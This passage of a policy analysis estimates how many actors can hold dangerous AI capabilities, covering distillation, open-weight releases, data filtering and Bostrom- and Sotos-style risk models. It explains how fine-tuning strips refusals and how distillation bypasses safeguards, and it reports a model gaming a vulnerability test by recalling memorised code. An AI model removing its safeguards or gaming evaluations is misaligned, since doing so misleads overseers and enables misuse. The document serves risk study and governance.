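Planning is hard because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x. With cheaper chips included, the price of training a model to a given capability falls a thousandfold in about four and a half years at 3x, a little over three years at 6x, and about a year and a half at 60x. *The Closing Window* warns that small, unmonitored computing clusters could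 eventually train dangerous models.

### Ten organisations, two years later

Suppose ten organisations can afford to train a model with a dangerous capability, and this number rises in proportion as the cost falls. The growth rates in this table are the published estimates, but the ten organisations and the yearly risk budget of 0.1% are invented.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Organisations after two years | With chips 49% better per dollar each year | Equal share of the budget, chips included |
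|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 90 | 200 | 0.0005% |
| 6x | 360 | 800 | 0.00013% |
| 16x | 2,560 | 5,700 | 0.00002% |

Each of the ten developers starts with a share of 0.01%. Even at the slowest rate, that share falls to a twentieth of its original size after two years, and safeguards probably could not improve as fast.

The proportional rule is a strong assumption, because it means halving the price always doubles the number of organisations able to pay. If doubling the number took a fourfold price cut instead, two years of better algorithms would turn the ten organisations into 30, 60 or 160.

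When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was probably the only developer with a model that good. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which takes its estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. By autumn 2025, 51 models with reasonably reliable compute estimates had scored 20 or more. The number of models grew faster at higher scores. Grok 3 scored 45 in February 2025, and 15 models had reached that score by September.

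The number of models can exceed the number of developers, because a single company may release half a dozen sizes at once. The models at or above GPT-4's level that MIRI or Ho and colleagues mention by name come from at least seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the South Korean company LG. If the number of developers had grown from one in proportion to better algorithms alone, it would have reached about 16 with algorithms improving 3x a year, 95 at 6x and over 1,100 at 16x.

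Seven is a minimum because it leaves out developers that neither study mentions and any that keep their models secret. But the true number would have to be more than ten times as high to match even the 6x estimate. So far, the number of developers seems to have grown much more slowly than falling prices would allow.

### Why so few have followed

A training run is only part of the cost of a model. A developer also pays for failed experiments and for engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. These engineers are scarce, and the leading companies are competing for them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.

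The leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs or when others discover them independently. Published estimates of algorithmic progress therefore describe what the best developers can do, and a newcomer may be a year or more behind.

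Data can be as big an obstacle. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. Chips can also be scarce, and export controls keep some countries from freely buying the best ones.

A developer that wants customers must then run its model for them. The cost of running a model is falling, though perhaps more slowly than the cost of training one. Tadepalli uses a figure of about 3.2x a year for the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Pooling that figure with three estimates based on training lowers it to 2.5x a year.

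The cost of running a model may hardly matter to someone planning a single attack. MIRI's analysis cites a study in which language models wrote working attacks on computer systems for about $24 per success. An attacker who wants only a few successful break-ins may need just a rented chip, rather than the data centre required to serve a large customer base.

Many organisations that could train a model of GPT-4's level have no reason to, because they can rent a better one for a small fee or download one for free. An organisation that wants a dangerous capability that public AI services block has more reason to train its own model. The modest number of developers so far therefore does not show that only a few organisations could become developers.

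### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation makes it cheaper to try to build a capable model. The developer trains a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions for customers. A newcomer can use another company's model as the teacher and benefit from that company's investment.

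The newcomer usually starts with a student that it has already pre-trained on ordinary text. It writes many prompts about the skills it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. For each prompt, the training program then adjusts the student's parameters so that the student gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student also gives answers similar to the teacher's on new prompts.

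A final answer may not reveal how the teacher reached it, so the newcomer can also request the reasoning and train the student to work through the same intermediate steps. Another method is to have the student attempt a task many times, use the teacher to grade each attempt against a list of criteria, and reinforce whatever earned a high grade. A company that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the single word the teacher produced, but customers of a public service usually see only the text.

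Distillation can save a lot of computing. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training computing. The 3% figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher. An estimate of technical progress should perhaps include it, but it is reasonable to leave it out when counting the actors that have a capability, because a newcomer can use a teacher that someone else has trained.

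Distillation lets a student model approach its teacher's abilities cheaply, but it does not by itself take anyone beyond the best existing teacher, so it adds developers behind the frontier without advancing it. It works best for the skills that the prompts cover. A student trained on a million programming answers may become good at programming and remain poor at chemistry.

Distillation transfers the teacher's safeguards poorly. If the prompts contain nothing dangerous, the teacher never refuses, so the training data contains no refusals for the student to learn. Training on the teacher's answers also doesn't copy the filters that a company runs around its model, because those are separate programs.

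A teacher model's refusals offer some protection. If it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, the student model has no answer to learn from. But the student may still acquire the general ability to plan and solve problems, which its developer can combine with specialist texts from elsewhere. The developer may then reach the capability to make pathogens more contagious well before it has safeguards to match.

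### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating the company's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Skills targeted |
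|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, control of computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use and coordination of tools |

The alleged methods closely match the steps of distillation. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, and other prompts had it grade answers. In a later phase of its campaign, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

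If an average answer had 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and a million tokens cost $15, both invented figures, 16 million answers would cost about $480,000 and DeepSeek's 150,000 would cost $4,500. The larger sum is less than half a percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on computing for GPT-4, though it doesn't include the cost of training the student model.

Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with "high confidence", using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the volumes. Anthropic also has a stake in these claims because it competes with all three developers and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

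There is a separate dispute over whether the conduct was unusual. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts and to competitors taking capabilities without permission.

The volumes alone do not show how much the three developers gained. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to support that claim if they were its only source, although a capable model can learn a lot from a small number of well-chosen examples. Epoch AI thinks distillation plausibly helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months, but notes an argument that Chinese developers' progress does not come from distillation alone.

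Anthropic also claims that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible given how distillation works, but Anthropic's post includes no tests of the three companies' models, and a developer could add its own safeguards after copying the skills.

Distillation is difficult to stop because each request can look like ordinary work. A single request for help with data analysis is harmless, and a provider can recognize a distillation campaign only when tens of thousands of similar requests come from coordinated accounts. Resellers make the pattern harder to see by mixing these requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The company has responded with detection software, stricter checks on new accounts and work on making its models' answers less useful for training. A provider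 that discovers a campaign can close the accounts, but the developer behind it keeps the answers it has already saved.

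## How open weights spread a capability beyond counting

A developer that distils someone else's model still has to train a student model of its own. If the developer of the stronger model publishes its weights, anyone with a suitable computer can download the model without training anything, so the price of a training run no longer limits how many actors have the capability.

### What a downloader receives

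Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives its parameters as very large files, usually with a licence and a small program for running them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people can run such a model on their own hardware, so that no request passes through the developer's computers, and that they can also modify it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller collection of texts.

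Open weights, like distilled models, come without the developer's filters. The files do include the model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing methods of making safeguards permanent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, also found that refusals barely hindered its testers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 study of two Chinese open models.

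A developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. It can delete the files from its own page and ask other websites to do the same, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. In 2023, Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights soon reached the public. A company that runs a closed model can fix a safeguard, ban a customer or withdraw the model, and AISI notes that publishing the weights permanently ends all these options.

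### The hardware

Running a large model mainly requires memory. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 640 gigabytes, which fills the memory of eight H100 chips and leaves no room for the text it is working on. Users can compress each parameter to half a byte so that the model runs on three of these chips, though this lowers quality somewhat. A small company could buy three chips, and an individual could rent them by the hour.

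Many users will pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6.

Smaller models run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a graduate-level science test in December 2024. Seven months later, a model from LG with 32 billion parameters scored 74%. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, LG's model takes up 16 gigabytes, about half of such a chip's memory. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so these models may lag somewhat further behind in everyday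 use.

### Shares without a count

Suppose that only one developer has a dangerous capability and may use the whole illustrative risk budget of 0.1% a year. It then publishes the weights. If a hundred people can make the capability work, each person's share falls to 0.001%. If a hundred thousand can, it falls to 0.000001%. A regulator cannot set a sensible limit for each person without knowing roughly how many there are, and it has no list of the people the limit would apply to.

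N is also hard to bring back down. A regulator can close one company's service to make room for another, but it cannot make people give up copies it doesn't know they have.

Download counts show roughly how far a model has spread, but not how many actors have the capability. They can overstate that number because one company's servers may download the same files hundreds of times, and many people download models that their computers can't run. They can also understate it because a single download can supply a service with a million users, and copies that people pass to each other are never counted. Kapoor and colleagues add that users may lack the expertise or computing power to do much with a model.

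Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million downloads come from 100,000 people, 10,000 of them can run the model at full quality, and 500 of those know how to get the dangerous capability out of it. N is then 500. If one of the 500 publishes a simple tool that does the difficult part, N could rise to 10,000 without any new downloads.

### Whom to charge

A regulator could hold the developer that releases a model responsible for everything anyone later does with it. This keeps N small and assigns the risk to the one party that could have prevented the release. The developer's p then includes the risk from every user. If 50,000 people can run the model, one in 10,000 of them attempts a catastrophe each year, and 1% of attempts succeed, the yearly risk is about 5%, or fifty times the budget. The developer would have to estimate all three numbers before releasing the model and could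 do little to change them afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control.

An open release also takes up its share of the risk budget indefinitely, because the developer can't free that share by retiring the model. If each release adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk, five releases use up a 0.1% budget. In practice the total may be lower, because attackers will often drop an old model for a better one. Attributing the risk to the original developer also leaves out anyone who makes a harmless model dangerous, for instance by fine-tuning it on pathogen research.

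Assigning each user a share of the risk budget would cover these modified models and attribute the risk to the person who decides to misuse them. But someone planning an attack will not register as a user, let alone prove that their risk is below 0.000001%. Kapoor and colleagues consider licence restrictions hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. They also found no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between a developer and its users.

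The companies that host open models for paying customers are easier to find. They know which models they run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them on monitoring. A regulator could give each host a share of the risk budget, as if it were the provider of a closed model. This approach would miss everyone who runs the model on their own machines, and probably most people who rent general-purpose cloud computers, since the owner of those computers may not know what its customers are running. Assigning shares to hosts therefore works better for a model that needs a rack of expensive chips than for one that fits on a gaming computer.

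A regulator could also assign hosts the risk from the use they can see and assign the original developer the rest. This would avoid counting any attack twice, but the developer's part would still be a guess.

### How long a capability stays closed

A new capability may be limited to a few companies that a regulator can name until someone publishes comparable weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

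For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score so far, found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and counted the days since. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is lenient, and the delay would be six months if the open model's central score had to be higher.

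The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

AISI measured only hacking ability. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. Its simulated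 networks also had no active defenders.

Others have produced similar figures. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on general ability and hacking. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from autumn 2026, one for hacking and one for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

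| Source | Open models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best of each day | general | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open models | visual reasoning | about 7 |
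| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 |

It is hard to say whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, an open model that Z.ai released in August, came close on one test. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch AI's broader index suggests that open models take longer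 to catch up.

Test results can also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in public code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

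None of these studies measured a delay for biological weapons, and AISI warns against extending its figures to other abilities. The delay also depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only as a service, and Alibaba does the same with some of its larger Qwen models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, which adds little to a delay of several months.

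### The case for publishing

Open release has large benefits that are left out of a budget covering only risks. Hospitals and banks can use an open model without sending confidential data to another company. Outside researchers can study a model's internals, which some safety research requires. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies with closed models regularly retire the ones that published results depend on. People who build on an open model also avoid the expense of training it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices.

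Publishing a model's weights also spreads power, because people who download them can make their own rules for using the model instead of following the developer's. Kapoor and colleagues caution that several kinds of research need the training data as well as the weights, and that open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, who worked with Campos on the risk framework, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a criminal group can.

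### Only the added risk?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the debate should be about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They propose an analysis in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
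5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, these studies had not established an increase in risk, but that doesn't show that the risks are small.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two threats. They judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models improved.

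Marginal risk helps decide whether a release makes things worse, but it is less useful for keeping total risk within a budget, because the baseline can rise with every release. Suppose the budget is a yearly risk of 0.1%, existing open models cause a risk of 0.05%, and each new model adds a tenth to the existing risk. Every release looks minor, but after ten the risk is 0.13%, which is over budget. A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the risk on one fixed date.

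The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and available, but warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow. Later fine-tuning may weaken the model's protections, so the framework recommends repeating the evaluation when predefined triggers occur.

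Kapoor and colleagues do not present their method as a complete rule for deciding on releases. It does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI systems take over.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a model's safeguards after release, a developer could instead try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They listed terms common in texts relevant to biological weapons and, in the strictest version of the filter, removed every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, and compared them on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology.

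The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on this biology and just as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. They found the models more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training.

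O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the harder thing to obtain. The harmless dataset and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant text along with the question, the filtered models could use it. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Their models were far smaller than leading models and had not been trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear how well the results apply to leading models. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge.

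In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and also regularly adjusted its parameters during training to make it worse at predicting medical writing. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model's grasp of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the model was smaller still.

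Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the data. But hacking draws on general programming skill, which comes from a great deal of ordinary code, so a developer could hardly filter out that code and still have a model that programs well.

Where filtering works, only people who can run the model and also find and supply the missing knowledge have the capability. They could be a much smaller group than everyone who can run the model. The group may not stay small, because anyone who restores the knowledge can publish the restored weights, and others can then use them without repeating the work.

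## Vulnerable-world arguments: when users hold the capability

Once a dangerous model is public, people nobody has vetted can use it. A company can screen its staff and dismiss anyone it distrusts, but a large enough group of strangers probably includes somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what this implies for technology in general.

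### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far, humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

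That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

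Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes and bio-doom

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The first physicist to notice this would want to keep it secret. But to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Sooner or later others would work it out, and no government could remove all the glass, metal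 and batteries.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that allows more destructive attacks can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. It would count if the same five people could in a year make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom calls this case "moderately easy bio-doom" and expects that civilisation would then probably be destroyed within a few years.

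A risk budget applies directly to bio-doom, because a single successful attack anywhere would cause the catastrophe. In the easy-nukes scenario, devastation would take hundreds of separate attacks, so the number of attackers matters as well as the chance that there is one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to carry out such an attack whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. Even if 95% of them failed or lost interest, the remaining 400 would each destroy a city.

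### When a few powerful actors have reason to do harm

The danger can also come from two governments that have no wish to destroy civilisation. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived fairly unscathed, so each would have had to fear that the other was about to strike. He calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have the ability and the incentive to devastate civilisation.

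In the budget's notation, easy nukes have a tiny p and an enormous N, while a safe first strike has a large p and an N of two. Bostrom says that a few states with nuclear weapons would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would ever strike first. The danger arises when fear or profit gives ordinary leaders a reason to strike. Keeping newcomers out does little to reduce this danger, because the risk each holder poses depends on what it expects the others to do.

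The harm in such cases can also be uncertain. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had shown a 1% chance of ignition, and settling the question had required ten more years of study. The leaders of the American bomb project might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. AI developers are in a similar position when they accept a risky training run because a rival would otherwise do it.

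A dangerous AI capability could therefore start as a problem of incentives among a few companies or states and, as it spreads, become a problem of misuse by people outside that group. An agreement among five developers might solve the first problem, but it would not bind people who already have the weights.

Bostrom describes two further types of vulnerability. In a "worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many actors each do slight damage because they have an incentive to, and the damage adds up to devastation. Shares of a budget suit this case fairly well, since a few holders could cheat without causing devastation. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden flaw that accidentally destroys civilisation, even though its users are well coordinated and believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Shares would not help there, because every holder would sincerely report far too low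 a p.

### Why the average risk has a minimum

Suppose a fraction f of holders attempt a catastrophe each year, and a fraction s of attempts succeed. The average annual risk per holder from deliberate misuse is f × s. Safeguards can reduce s, but f depends mostly on human nature. Bostrom argues that for any action, however imprudent or immoral, some residual fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen.

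If the average risk per holder cannot fall below some positive number, any fixed budget limits how many people can hold the capability, just as p_min limits the number of companies. If one holder in a million makes an attempt each year and a tenth of attempts succeed, the illustrative budget of 0.1% a year allows 10,000 holders. A popular open model could have more capable users than that.

Bostrom's one in a million is a fraction of people, though, not a yearly rate. If the residual were a fixed set of people who acted as soon as they could, nearly all the danger would come when a group acquired the capability. A group of 180,000 would have about a 16% chance of including at least one member of the residual. If it included none, it would be safe until somebody new joined. But new people keep joining and existing holders can change their minds, so some yearly risk remains.

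Nobody can measure f directly for a capability that hardly anyone has yet. The nearest evidence is that two organisations, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and Al-Qaeda, sought both nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would likely have used them. This makes it hard to believe that f is zero, but we can't infer from it whether f is one in a million or one in a billion.

### The lifetime of a civilisation

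Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned this reasoning into a formula. He assumes that E entities each control some means of ending civilisation, that each has the same probability P of using it in a given year, and that they act independently. The first use ends civilisation. The probability that civilisation survives for y years is then

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

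His E and P are the N and p of a risk budget, and for a single year the formula is the one behind the equal share. Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime, the time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended:

y = ln(0.5) / (E ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP).

To estimate how large E could become, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of medical and biological papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The papers carried about 1.56 million different author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. This smaller group might be able to use a civilisation-ending genetic technique if someone discovered one. Sotos puts E today at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, and says that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms.

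With 180,000 holders and a risk of one in a million per holder per year, a society's median lifetime is about 3.9 years. To keep the total risk to no more than 1% over a century, the society would have to limit each holder's risk to about 5.6 in ten billion per year.

| Holders | Median lifetime if each has a yearly risk of one in a million | Yearly risk allowed per holder for a total of 1% in a century |
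|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 1 in 30 million |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 1 in 300 million |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 8 months | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row resembles one of Sotos's scenarios, in which hospitals around the world employ about a million people to write genetic programs for individual cancer patients and package them in viruses. He doubts that human nature allows a yearly risk as low as one in a billion, let alone one in ten billion.

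These lifetimes assume that the number of holders, N, is constant. If N grows at a continuous rate r, a median of y years shrinks to ln(1 + ry)/r. For example, if N starts at 3,000 and doubles every year, the median falls from 231 years to a little over seven. Most of the danger in those seven years comes from people who did not have the capability at the start.

### Counting lost years

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos applies the same formula to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. He treats it as one more entity able to end civilisation. If 3,000 molecular biologists can already do so, and the system is no more dangerous than any one of them, its arrival shortens civilisation's median lifetime by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the loss is less than seven hours. Even a system with a 5% yearly chance of ending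 civilisation adds only as much risk as 50,000 people with a yearly chance of one in a million each, and Sotos expects that many people to have the capability before a superintelligence arrives.

When harm is measured in lost years, each newcomer matters less as the number of holders grows, because little lifetime remains to be lost. A newcomer looks harmless only because the existing risk is already far too high, as with developers who each have an 80% chance of building a deadly system. A single system with a 5% yearly risk carries fifty times the risk allowed by a budget of 0.1% a year. Counting a superintelligence as one holder is also doubtful, since software can run in many copies.

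### An earlier model with more attackers

Sotos built on Cooper's model in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). As Sotos describes it, Cooper imagined a population of ten billion, growing by 2% a year, in which each person has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a biological agent. An average release kills half the population. Cooper found that the population would take 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, which he counted as extinction.

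With those odds, ten billion people would release about a thousand agents a year, and civilisation would probably be devastated, by Bostrom's definition, within a day. The 8,000-year figure is millions of times longer because it measures the time until the last survivors die, not the time until the first great catastrophe. Survivors probably last that long because each plague also kills potential attackers. Once only a few hundred thousand people were left, there would be a release every few decades, and births between releases could roughly make up for the deaths.

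### Unequal risks and uncertain ones

Real holders don't all have the same p. Sotos claims that any spread around the average makes survival less likely than his formula gives, and that his short lifetimes are therefore a best case. This is true if the holders differ from one another and their average is fixed. If two holders each carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, the probability of getting through a year is 99.8001%. If one carries no risk and the other 0.2%, it is 99.8%.

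When every holder's risk is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the sum of the risks. How the risk is distributed matters much more when one holder is almost certain to act. If a thousand holders each have an independent 0.1% chance of ending civilisation in a given year, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving that year. If one holder is determined to end civilisation and sure to succeed, and the other 999 are harmless, the average risk is still 0.1% but the chance of survival is zero.

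The claim fails if the spread in p comes from our ignorance. Suppose all 180,000 holders have the same p, but we don't know whether it is 0.1 or 1.9 in a million and consider both equally likely. The average is still one in a million. After 3.9 years, the chance of survival is 60%, compared with 50% if p were known to be exactly one in a million. After fifty years, it is about 20%, compared with roughly one in 8,000. Nearly all of the long-run chance of survival comes from the possibility that p is the lower value.

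Sotos suggests that his model could explain why we see no other civilisations among roughly 10^24 stars, because in the model only one civilisation in 10^24 survives 80 median lifetimes. (The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents such civilisations from forming or lasting the Great Filter.) But if just 1% of civilisations had a p of zero, 1% would survive indefinitely, and the explanation would fail.

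Not knowing p relaxes a yearly risk budget no more than shared doubt about a safety method does, because the year's risk still depends on the average p. Most of that average may come from a few people whose p is far higher, or from the chance that our low estimate is badly wrong.

### The lone attacker and the powerful one

Sotos counts everyone with the full means to end civilisation, including a way to deliver the weapon. Whether most people with some biological knowledge could ever qualify is disputed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from many actors with few resources or a few actors with many. They modelled an attack as a series of independent steps, all of which the attacker must complete. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors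 are common and very powerful ones rare. They concluded that if an attack happened, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try once.

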